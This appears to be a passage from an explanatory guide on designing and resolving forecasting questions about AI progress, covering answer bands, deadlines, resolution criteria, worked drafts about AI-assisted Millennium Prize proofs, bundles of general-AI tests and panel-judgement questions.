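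Multiple choice works best for outcomes with no natural order, such as which company will lead a ranking. Exactly one option has to come true, as *Metaculus introduces multiple choice questions* explains, so the list usually needs "another company" or "none by the deadline". For ordered bands, the ordinary logarithmic score ignores how close a forecast was, because it counts only the probability given to the correct band. Suppose a benchmark score turns out to be 30%. One forecaster gave 20% to the correct band and the rest to the band just below, while another gave 20% to the correct band and the rest to scores above 60%. Both get the same log score, although the first was much closer. The ranked probability score fixes this by adding up each forecaster's Brier scores on whether the result will pass each threshold between bands.

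A writer could instead publish each rung as a separate yes-or-no question. These questions are easy to understand, but forecasters can contradict themselves by giving a higher chance to "above 38%" than to "above 27%". The answers also aren't independent. A score of 65% would resolve all five rungs as yes, so somebody who had expected slow progress would appear to have made several mistakes instead of one.

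### Open ends and "never"

The outcomes that would change beliefs most are often at the ends of the scale. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders gave 18% to "less than 3 months", and no other band got more. That band includes both a doubling time of 2.9 months, which means 18-fold growth in a year, and one of 1.5 months, which means 256-fold growth. Splitting it would have been more useful than separating 6 to 6.5 months from 6.5 to 7, which had 3% each.

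For numeric questions, Metaculus recommends leaving an end of the range open if there is even a small chance that the answer will fall beyond it, but making the range no wider than necessary. Manifold also recommends a narrow range, because a wide one spreads traders' money too thinly, and suggests a logarithmic scale when the top of the range is many times the bottom. A logarithmic scale suits questions about time horizons and revenue. A question about METR's time horizon also needs an open upper end, since models have previously exceeded what METR's tasks could measure.

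The software may also limit what people can express. *AI forecasting one year in* reviews a contest on the platform Hypermind, which restricted how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his 90% range for one benchmark would have included the result without the restriction. For the MATH benchmark, he thought he would very likely have been wrong anyway.

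Date questions have the extra problem that the event may never happen. *FOReCAst dev.jsonl*, a file of forecasting questions, includes one about when George R. R. Martin's novel *The Winds of Winter* will be released. The recorded answer is "above_upper_bound", meaning the book had not appeared by the last date on the scale. The answer would be the same whether the book came out a month later or never.

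The same happens when people forecast when AI will be able to do nearly all AI research. Two forecasters might both give a 40% chance to "after 2050", although one means the 2050s and the other means never. If that difference matters, the writer should add a yes-or-no question with a much later deadline. Asking "If it happens, when?" hides even more, because someone who thinks the event has only a 5% chance can give the same date as someone who is sure of it. A forecast that puts some probability on "never" has no average date, but it still has a median if "never" has less than half the probability. A report should give the chance that the event won't happen by the last date alongside that median.

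### How far away the deadline should be

A deadline should be early enough for the answer to be useful, but late enough for people with different views to make different predictions. For example, METR's time horizon doubles every seven months at its old growth rate and every 3.6 months at its new one. Starting from 40 hours, these rates give 54 and 71 hours after three months, a difference small enough to be measurement error. After a year they give about 130 and 400 hours, a difference that is much easier to detect.

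Short deadlines also produce many uninformative answers. Dai and colleagues had language models write questions with windows of up to 30 days, and 64.2% of them resolved "no" only because the event hadn't happened in time. These answers often barely moved the market.

Long deadlines delay what we learn from a question, sometimes until the answer is no longer useful. Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed 111 questions about AI progress that it had commissioned in 2019, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, only 69 had resolved unambiguously.

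A writer can repeat the same question with several deadlines. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the benchmark ForecastBench does this with questions about data such as share prices, which ask how likely the value is to be above its current level at eight dates from a week to ten years away. The imaginary forecaster, whose ultimate question resolves at the end of 2028, might choose June 2027 and December 2027. The June answer would come early enough for her to change her plans, and the December deadline would allow more time for slower trends to appear. The two answers would be related, so she shouldn't treat them as separate pieces of evidence of equal weight.

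### Deadlines just before a release

Moving a question's deadline by one day can change whether a forecast looks too high or too low. In 2021, forecasters in the Hypermind contest predicted that the best score on MATH would rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by 30 June 2022. On that day, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) reported 50.3% in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. Until then, the best published score was still 6.9%, so a 29 June deadline would have made the forecasters seem too optimistic about AI progress instead of far too pessimistic.

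The organisers heard that the timing was a coincidence, and no question writer could have planned for it. Other delays are predictable. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and often publishes much later. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but METR added it to its results only on 4 February 2026. A question about the longest horizon METR had published by 31 December would have missed that model. Official statistics also come out after a delay. Dai and colleagues examined 50 questions that their system couldn't resolve and found that nine depended on an event or data release outside the question's window.

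The solution is to set one date for the event and a later date for the evidence. For example, a question could cover models that the public can use by 31 December 2027 and resolve on the figures METR has published by 31 March 2028. If the forecaster needs an answer by the end of 2027, she could move both dates three months earlier. For data that come out on a known day, Metaculus recommends closing the question to forecasts just before the release and resolving it just after. Developers' release dates are less certain, but if a company usually launches its main model in the spring, a June deadline will make the question more informative about that model than a March one.

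## Writing and testing the resolution criteria

After choosing a measure, a threshold and a deadline, the writer needs resolution rules that a stranger could apply. Starting with the question's purpose lets her check each detail against it.

### An order for drafting

The forecaster could turn the replication question, on whether AI agents can reproduce most of a year's leading machine-learning papers without help, into criteria like this:

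1. State the intent in one sentence: "We want to know whether AI agents can carry out ordinary machine-learning research on their own."
2. Define each term. "Leading papers" are the ones a named conference selected for talks in 2026. To "reproduce" a paper, the agents must write the code themselves and get the main result within a stated margin. "Most" means more than half. "Without help" means that nobody advises the agents after they start.
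3. Name a source and a fallback. The source is the first full report from a named tester that didn't build the agents. If that tester publishes nothing, a report from any other outside group that tested at least 50 of the papers will do.
4. Fix the dates and the time zone. The report must be public by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027.
5. List borderline cases and rule on each. Agents that download the original code fail. A technician who restarts a crashed machine hasn't helped.
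6. Decide what happens if the source vanishes or the evidence never arrives. If nobody runs such a test, the organisers annul the question.

The last step is easy to forget. If the default were No, a No could mean that the agents failed or that the tester ran out of money, and only the first is very informative about AI research. The layoffs question doesn't need this rule, because if no company announces layoffs, that is the answer. Changing the default changes what a No means, so the forecaster should then re-estimate the question's VOI.

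A deadline without a time zone can be ambiguous. When a company in San Francisco announces something at 11:30 pm on New Year's Eve, it is already 7:30 am on New Year's Day in UTC. Metaculus asks writers to specify the time zone and the units, and to put long details in fine print below the main criteria. It also rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the questions are important enough to justify the work.

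### Six common faults

Parallel's 2019 guide, *Best practices for question writing*, lists six ways a question can fail to capture what its writer wanted to know.

The first is ambiguity, where a term has several meanings. One of the guide's examples is "hardcoded knowledge". If a question requires a game-playing program to use no hardcoded knowledge, forecasters may disagree about whether its programmers can tell it the rules of the game.

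A question can also be underspecified, meaning the words are clear but the rules don't cover every outcome. Suppose a question resolves Yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. An article might find that the software is better at transcribing business meetings and worse at almost everything else. The writer should have specified the recordings in advance.

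A resolution is spurious when an event meets the letter of the criteria but the development the question was meant to detect hasn't happened. The guide gives the example of a question about whether a government will nationalise an AI lab. If the United States nationalised Ford to rescue car manufacturing, and Ford had a research division for self-driving cars, the question could resolve yes. Requiring AI to be the company's main business would exclude this case.

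Trivial pathways are harder to notice. The answer may be correct by any reading but depend on something the writer doesn't care about. The guide's example is a question about when a program will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human. Few researchers were interested in the yearly competition, so the date depended mostly on whether a well-funded team entered. If the writer wants to know what AI could do, the question might also count a result that experts are nearly certain a competent lab could achieve if it tried, although the answer would then depend on the experts' judgement.

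The fifth fault is a badly tuned parameter, such as the $100 trillion threshold for investment in AI research.

The last fault is an incentive to misreport probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2030 will score best by reporting the lowest number the site allows, because nobody will be scored if it happens. Writers can avoid this by asking about earlier warning signs, since forecasters can still be scored if those occur.

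Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, sorts the problems more broadly into questions that are ambiguous, misaligned with what the asker cares about, or uncompelling. Spurious resolutions and trivial pathways are both kinds of misalignment. Parallel's list leaves out uncompelling questions. That omission matters on sites where people forecast for interest rather than money, because even a question with excellent criteria is of little use if nobody wants to answer it.

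Gil also considers who each fault harms. If forecasters notice that rescuing Ford would count, they will include the chance of a rescue in their forecasts, and the person worried about AI will get a probability that is too high. If they don't notice, that person gets the intended forecast, but the forecasters lose points if the rescue happens. A writer who checks only whether forecasters complained could therefore miss the faults that harmed her most.

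### A first draft: "solved by AI"

Imagine that someone in January 2026 wants to know whether AI can make a decisive contribution to the hardest problems in mathematics. She writes:

*Will AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2027? This question resolves Yes if AI solves one of the seven problems before 1 January 2027.*

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude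 with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Under the first draft, one person could answer Yes because Claude found essential parts of the proof, and another could answer No because a mathematician chose the direction. Both would be following the criteria. Writers of real questions have drawn the line in several places:

| Question | What AI must do | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus (2024) | Operate independently | Probably fails |
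| *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* | Produce the whole argument, with no new mathematical insights from people | Almost certainly fails |
| *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* | Be credited as the principal solver | Arguable |
| LEAP's version | At least "substantially assist" | Passes |

The January question would have been tested before November. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians and that the result had passed a check in Lean. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), the mathematicians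 coordinated the work, which took 88 hours, but did not contribute as subject experts.

This looks much closer to AI working alone, but even here people disputed the credit. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises a complaint by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on the problem with Alpöge for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data, but he said it did not answer the question about training. A criterion that rules out human insights could therefore depend on facts that only the developer knows.

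### A second draft: waiting for the prize

The writer might try to avoid these arguments by leaving the decision to the institute that set the problems:

*Will the Clay Mathematics Institute award a Millennium Prize before 1 January 2027 for a solution found by AI?*

This has an authoritative source and a clear event. But under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution has to go through several stages:

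1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute publishes it. Clay can relax some of the conditions on the publication.
2. At least two years pass.
3. The solution gains general acceptance among mathematicians, in Clay's judgement.
4. Clay decides whether the solution deserves detailed consideration. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area.
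5. Clay considers the committee's report and decides whether to award a prize.

A solution had to be in print before the end of 2024 to win a prize before 2027. So when the writer published her question in January 2026, the answer for any new proof was already No, unless Clay changed its rules. Even if a journal had published the Riemann proof on the day of its release, the prize could not have been awarded before 20 November 2028.

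The delay is intentional. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". On 4 December, the institute called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), but anticipated that rigorous human understanding would be arduous to reach. Clay wants mathematicians to understand a solution, not only know that it is correct. That is a reasonable aim for a prize, but it makes the prize a slow indicator of what AI can do.

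Extending the deadline to 2035 would allow for the delay but could still produce a false No. The rules let Clay withhold a prize if it can't decide who deserves the credit, which is a real possibility after the Navier–Stokes dispute. They also provide for prizes to people, so the question writer would have to decide whether an award to Alpöge counts as an award to AI. Clay keeps its deliberations confidential and doesn't explain its decisions to the people whose work it evaluates, so forecasters might never learn why there was no award.

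Daily Baltic reports that OpenAI has said it won't seek the prize. This may matter less than it seems, because nobody can apply by sending Clay a solution. A suitable journal has to publish the proof. The same rule creates a problem for the question with the 2030 deadline, which accepts "an officially accepted CMI submission" as evidence even though no such thing exists.

Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* is a real market on Clay's decision to award the prize, whoever the solver is. Its rules require "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". But a solver can settle Navier–Stokes either by proving that the solutions always stay smooth or by finding one case where they break down, as Smithsonian magazine explains. OpenAI's system found a breakdown. Clay's rules treat both directions alike, so Clay could award the prize and traders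 could still argue that the market should resolve No. The market also lists 23 organisations as sources without ranking them, so traders can't tell from the rules which one to follow if the sources disagree.

At one point, traders on this market put the chance of an award before 2027 at 3%. If that was right, the answer would have provided, on average, at most 0.19 bits of information about anything else.

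### A third draft: a machine check and a rule for credit

The writer can get an earlier answer by separating whether the proof is correct from who found it:

*Before 2027, will someone release a verified solution to a Millennium Prize Problem that includes an essential step found by AI?*

*Intent: to learn whether AI can make a decisive contribution to one of these problems, alone or with people.*

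*This question resolves Yes if all of the following are true:*

- *By 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2026, someone publicly releases a complete solution to P versus NP, the Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness, Yang–Mills existence and mass gap, the Hodge conjecture, or the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. A proof or a disproof counts if it answers the question in Clay's official description.*
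- *By 31 March 2027, the Lean Focused Research Organization or the Mathlib Initiative confirms that the solution passes a check in Lean, adds no unproved assumptions, and addresses the official problem. If neither organisation is able to do this, or there is no Lean version, three specialists with no ties to the developer can confirm the solution instead.*
- *In a signed public statement, the people releasing the solution credit an AI system with at least one step that the solution needs and that they did not supply.*

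*Clay doesn't have to recognise the solution. If the solution appears in time but nobody completes the check by 31 March, the organisers will annul the question.*

The two named organisations maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics. Both endorsed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November, the day after its release, and Alpöge had already credited Claude. The Riemann proof alone would have resolved the question as Yes within about a day. Navier–Stokes could have done so earlier, since OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal system and links to the Lean files. OpenAI's own check would not have been enough for a Yes, but outsiders could repeat it.

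A computer can check that a proof supports the statement written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the right one. For example, a solution to the Yang–Mills problem must mathematically construct certain theories from physics and prove that they have a positive "mass gap", which roughly means that their lightest particle has some mass. MathWorld describes a 2026 submission in Lean that achieved a construction but left the mass gap open. The submission could pass every automatic check and still be only part of a solution.

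Problems with similar names can also cause mistakes. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The Poincaré conjecture on Clay's list is a different problem, which Grigori Perelman solved in 2002–2003. Someone who saw only a headline about AI and "the Poincaré conjecture" could easily resolve the first draft incorrectly. The third draft names the six eligible problems, so neither Poincaré conjecture counts. This works only if the list is correct, and *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* left P versus NP out of its list.

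| Event in 2026 | "Solved by AI" | Clay's prize | Machine check and credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, September | Probably Yes, with a dispute over credit | No | Yes, once outsiders confirm it |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Arguable | No | Yes, on 21 November |
| Partial Yang–Mills result | No, but "solve" is undefined | No | No |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré | No, but easy to misread | No | No |

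The third draft was written with hindsight. A writer in January 2026 could have known that AI companies were producing proofs in Lean, but not that the winning proofs would be in Lean, so the draft also allows specialists to check an ordinary proof. The specialists might not have finished by March, which would have left the question without an answer.

The rule for credit is also deliberately generous. A Yes means that AI found something essential, but not that it could have worked without a mathematician. A writer who also cares about that should ask a second question about whether people supplied any mathematical ideas after setting the problem. A single question that used a compromise term such as "principal solver" would leave readers unsure which of the two a Yes meant.

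### Three tests before publication

Metaculus recommends the psychologist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test. The test is to imagine giving the question to someone who can see the whole future, and to check whether they could answer it without asking what the writer meant. The first draft fails because a clairvoyant could watch every exchange between Alpöge and Claude and would still need to ask how much guidance was too much. Under the third draft, the clairvoyant only has to look for a public statement of credit.

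A question can pass this test and still be impossible to resolve, because real people have less evidence than a clairvoyant. "Did OpenAI's model train on Buckmaster's drafts?" has a definite answer, but outsiders can't check it. The writer should also ask whether someone with an internet connection could find the answer in a reasonable time.

In the second test, two people who didn't write the question rule separately on a set of invented cases. Here are some for the third draft:

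| Invented case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| A mathematician finds the whole proof, and AI translates it into Lean | No. AI found none of the steps |
| AI finds the proof, and people translate it into Lean | Yes |
| AI learned a crucial idea from users' unpublished drafts | Yes, if the people releasing the proof didn't supply the idea themselves |
| A counterexample to the Hodge conjecture disappears when mathematicians exclude one special case | No. Clay's rules treat such a problem as still open |
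| A company credits its AI with a step, but a co-author denies it | No, unless published records of the work support the company |
| Someone finds an error in the proof a year after resolution | The answer stands, with a note |

If the two people disagree on a case, the writer adds a ruling to the fine print. She only needs to cover cases that are reasonably likely. Suppose that in January 2026 she thought there was a 20% chance of a proof involving AI, and that a mathematician would guide three quarters of such proofs. A rule that was unclear about guidance would have a 15% chance of causing a dispute, which is far too high. The chance that someone finds a serious error in Lean during the year is much smaller, so a short sentence about that is enough.

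The ruling on unpublished drafts would count a result even if the model merely repeated an idea from a mathematician's private notes, which would be much less impressive. But a stricter rule would make the question's answer depend on a company's training data, so it seems better to accept this flaw and disclose it.

The third test is to look for an easy trick that produces a Yes. Gil relays a story about a Polymarket question on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The market compared his total number of tweets at the beginning and end of the week, so deleting old tweets lowered the count. During a live stream, somebody paid him a couple of hundred dollars and offered more if he deleted tweets, and he deleted a lot of them. At least one trader made $30,000 and another lost $15,000.

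For the third draft, someone might add a false assumption to the Lean files or prove a slightly easier statement. The outside check is meant to catch both. A company that sells AI loses little by giving AI too much credit, and both the September and November proofs came from people at such companies. But the company would first need a real solution to a Millennium problem, which is extremely hard to fake. It could more easily cause a false No by holding its proof back until January. A second question with a later deadline would reduce that problem.

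Writers can also pay people to find flaws. Gil noted in 2021 that Polymarket offered bounties of hundreds of dollars for flaws in its criteria. Language models make the search cheaper, though people still have to decide which flaws matter.

### Repairs after publication

Even a careful writer will sometimes find a fault in a question after people have started forecasting. She can clarify the criteria, annul the question, or replace it with a better one.

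A clarification works well if it settles a point that hardly anyone has relied on. Adding a time zone in February 2026 would have upset nobody, but defining "by AI" on 21 November would have decided the result after everyone knew the facts. Metaculus strongly discourages changes once a question is open, and usually records any that are made in the question and its comments. Some platforms reserve the right to change their criteria at any time, but forecasters then have to trust whoever makes the changes.

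Annulment treats everyone equally, but it wastes the time they spent. It can also distort the forecasts that people make beforehand. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances to what will happen under the first draft, and expects the organisers to annul it if a mathematician guided the AI:

- No proof involving AI: 80%, resolves No
- Proof with a guiding mathematician: 15%, annulled
- Proof by AI alone: 5%, resolves Yes

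She gets a score only if the question resolves, so the best forecast for her to report is 5 / (80 + 5), or about 6%. A reader might conclude that she thinks AI is very unlikely to help prove a Millennium problem, although she gives that a 20% chance. Old wording often stops working because AI has progressed in a surprising way. If organisers annul questions mainly when that happens, their record of resolved questions will make progress look slower than it was.

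One remedy is to ask forecasters separately for the probability that a question will be annulled. Gil describes how the prediction market Augur let people buy shares that paid out if a question turned out to be invalid. Forecasters could treat a high price for these shares as a warning to stay away, and those who found a fault could profit by buying them. But an earlier version of Augur also paid people for invalid questions, so scammers created them on purpose.

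Often the best way to fix a flawed question is to open a successor question. If the writer had noticed the problem with "solved by AI" in March, she could have closed the first draft to new forecasts, opened the third draft beside it, and eventually scored the old forecasts by the old rules. This doesn't hurt the early forecasters, and it gives everyone a better question. But someone still has to resolve the old question, and having two similar questions open at once can split people's attention.

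### The letter or the intent

Sometimes the written criteria give a clear answer that is obviously not the one the writer intended. Gil cites a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched a missile, but the department declined to discuss its path, so the market resolved No. The company that ran the market argued that traders had a duty to know the rules.

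One argument for following the letter of the rules is that forecasters have often bet money or spent many hours relying on the rules as written. If organisers can override those rules, forecasters have to predict the organisers' opinions as well as the event. Discretion also makes corruption easier, since an organiser could bet on an answer and then choose it.

The case for resolving by intent is that people ask questions to learn about the world, and a No that results from a missing press release doesn't help them do that. It is also hard to anticipate everything, especially over many years, and very detailed rules can make a question worse. For example, a question about whether the US Congress will pass a particular AI bill is easy to resolve, but the answer will be No if lawmakers move the whole text into a larger bill. "Will Congress enact a law like this one?" is vaguer but closer to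 what most people want to know. Gil therefore thinks some ambiguity can be useful if a trusted person will interpret it.

A reasonable compromise is to follow the letter of the criteria when it is clear and the stated intent when it isn't, but people disagree about what is clear. The published question should therefore state the intent so that forecasters can take it into account, and someone without a stake in the answer should apply it. If the letter produces a misleading result, the organisers can keep that result for scoring and add a note about what happened. Forecasters who wanted to know about U can then update on the event instead of the official answer.

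Traders on *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* ran into the limits of this approach. Martin Modrák asked where the creator would draw the line between an algorithm that solves a problem by itself and a mathematician who uses a computer for one step. He thought the title implied that only the first would count, but wasn't sure about an algorithm built specially for the problem. Another trader noticed that the title allowed until the end of 2028, while the market closed at the end of 2027. The letter of the question can settle the deadline, because the date in the title is part of the claim, but it can't settle how much of the work AI has to do. Without a stated intent, the creator would have to make up a rule for that after seeing who had bet on what.

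## Resolving broad concepts such as general AI: bundles of tests and panels of judges

The imaginary forecaster's ultimate question is whether AI will be able to do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028. Like "general AI" or "rapid progress", this concept covers so many skills that no single measure can settle the question. For such concepts, question writers usually either list several tests and require one AI system to pass them all, or ask a panel of people to judge whether the event has happened.

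### Two bundles of tests

Metaculus has run the two best-known bundles since 2020. Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) asks when a single system will first be able to do four things that a typical college-educated person should find easy:

- Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The test must be of the type that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former competition for chatbots.
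- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

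Barnett (2020) wrote the harder version, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A Manifold market of the same name copies its criteria, which only some people could meet:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges do their best to expose the machine.
- Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions.
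- Score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large collection of questions from many fields.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only one answer to each.

Both questions also require the system to be "unified", which is meant to exclude four separate programs sold under one name. For example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report what it is doing in the game.

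In mid-2026, both questions were still open on Metaculus. The weaker one had about 1,800 forecasters and a median forecast of 3 September 2027, and the harder one had about 1,900 forecasters and a median of 8 November 2030. Since October 2025, the harder question's median had moved almost three years earlier, from October 2033, while the weaker question's had moved 19 days later, from 15 August 2027.

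The AI progress that brought the hard bundle three years closer probably affected the easy one too. The easy bundle's forecast date did not move closer by as much, partly because every month without a resolution rules out some early dates. That date may also depend less and less on what AI can do.

### The slowest test sets the date

A system has to pass every test in a bundle, so the question can't resolve until the last result is in. Each result requires AI to become good enough and then somebody to run the test:

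Date of the bundle = latest, over all tests, of (date when AI can pass + wait for a published result)

Suppose AI can already pass all four tests in a bundle, and developers publish three of the results within weeks. The last test needs special judges, and each year there is a 20% chance that someone organises it. After three years, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that nobody has. A reader who looked only at the unresolved question might wrongly conclude that AI can't pass all four tests.

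Easy tests can also delay resolution. A school mathematics exam is hardly an obstacle in a year when AI found an essential part of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so developers have little interest in publishing a score on it. The criteria also accept a "confident credible statement" from developers that their system could pass, but a developer still has to care enough about a 1980s Atari game to make that statement. The answer is backdated to the day the system and its capabilities first became public, which corrects for some of the delay, provided someone eventually tests the right system.

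The Turing test is more problematic. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, reconstructs the competition's format from archived web pages. The final had four judges and four rounds. In each round, each judge spent 25 minutes questioning one program and one person, and by the end every judge had questioned every program. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. Mitsuku, which won the lesser bronze medal in 2018, fell far short of that.

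The post calls this the hardest of the four tests, because judges who find a weakness can keep exploiting it. Being too capable is also a weakness. Mitsuku's creator pointed out that a chatbot that knows the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human.

The pass mark, half the judges, was also badly placed. A perfect imitation would leave each judge guessing, with a 50% chance of picking the program. With four judges, the chance that at least two pick it is 11/16, or 69%, so a perfect program would fail almost one contest in three. More judges would make this worse, because the pass mark equals a perfect program's average score. With 40 judges, a perfect program would pass 56% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 40% of those judges would raise that to 92%. The Metaculus question requires a system to pass "reliably", which is hard to interpret when a perfect system would often fail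 the test.

The competition dropped its judges in 2019 and then ended. Metaculus later opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. About a month later, Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous, presumably because the competition no longer existed to award the medal. The general-AI question avoided this problem because it accepts any test of the same type, but people can disagree about which tests qualify.

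People do disagree about whether AI has met the conditions. According to Blockchain News (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February that AI had met all of them except the Atari game. But Metaculus' administrators have interpreted the silver medal as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, which is much harder than fooling a casual user. The question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* attracted 791 forecasters, who put the chance at 60%. In late 2024 it was closed to forecasts but not yet resolved.

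Developers may have reasons not to help resolve a question. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* sold their shares after deciding that resolving the market required someone to bother running the test and someone to build a leading model that would try to pass as human. The trader expected companies to prevent their models from doing that, which could delay resolution by years.

A writer can solve part of this problem by naming an organiser. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves only on the test that the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit, will arrange, with three judges and 24 hours of interviews. The foundation could still fail to hold the test, but forecasters know whose plans to follow.

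### Why bundles are still useful

Despite these problems, a bundle has advantages that are hard to get otherwise. Everyone can read the tests in advance. If a system passes them, sceptics can't deny that it passed, though they can still argue that the tests were too easy. Thousands of people can forecast the same event for years, and their forecasts remain comparable.

Combining very different tests also protects against spurious resolutions. A developer can train a model for one benchmark, but conversation, exams and building a model car have little in common. The individual results are useful even before the bundle resolves. If a system passes every test except the car, readers know that robotics is missing. Writers should therefore publish each test as a separate question alongside the bundle.

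Bundles of tests can change, though, and they still rely on small panels of judges. The weaker question originally allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Outsiders could rarely have checked this, and the criteria no longer include the limit. Both questions also contain words that someone has to interpret, such as "reliably" and "unified". If people dispute whether a system meets the weaker question's criteria, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The harder question has a similar committee and lets Metaculus' administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed.

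Developers can also tune their models to fixed tests, and each test covers only a narrow part of intelligence. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* therefore proposes that judges design tasks that the AI hasn't seen and that measure useful work instead of the ability to fool people. Such tasks are harder to prepare for, but they make the result depend more on the judges.

### Asking what a panel will say

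A panel can go further and consider all the evidence available at the deadline, including tests that nobody had invented when the question was written. In 2025, LEAP used this approach for a question about AI progress by 2030. Participants read descriptions of three scenarios:

| Scenario | Software | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Some can unload a dishwasher, more slowly than most people |
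| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | They wash dishes as fast as people |
| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers | They can help in any home or factory |

The full descriptions also cover research, creative work and everyday assistance. LEAP then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%.

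Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, which confused a forecast of how people will vote with the probability that something will happen. In December 2025, the blogger titotal pointed out that the report had mixed up three questions. The survey asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid", but a footnote described this as the probability that the panel would choose it, and the main text described it as the probability of rapid progress itself.

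To see how much this matters, take a forecaster who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she expects the panel to say so with 90% probability. If it isn't, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the panel will say "rapid" anyway. In titotal's example, her probability that the panel says "rapid" is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 36%

The numbers can differ even if the panel is unbiased. If it has a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, the probability that it rules yes is 28%, which is still above her own 23%.

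The calculation can also run backwards. Call her probability that the panel says "rapid" r, the chance that it says so when progress is rapid s, and the chance that it says so when progress isn't rapid f. Her belief in rapid progress is then

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

If r is 23%, and s and f are still 90% and 20%, p is 0.03 / 0.70, or about 4%. With the unbiased panel, p is 16%. People with very different expectations about AI could therefore report the same number.

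The survey's actual question is about the share of votes, which adds another difference. Suppose she expects 60% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 40% if it isn't. The majority will then always be right, so her probability that most panelists choose "rapid" is 23%, the same as her probability that progress is rapid. But the share she expects to choose "rapid", on average, is 0.23 × 60% + 0.77 × 40%, or about 45%.

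Her best answer also depends on how LEAP scores it. According to titotal, LEAP uses squared error, so her best answer is the average. Under absolute error it would be 40%, because that is the more likely of the two shares. It seems unlikely that many people worked this out in the middle of a long survey.

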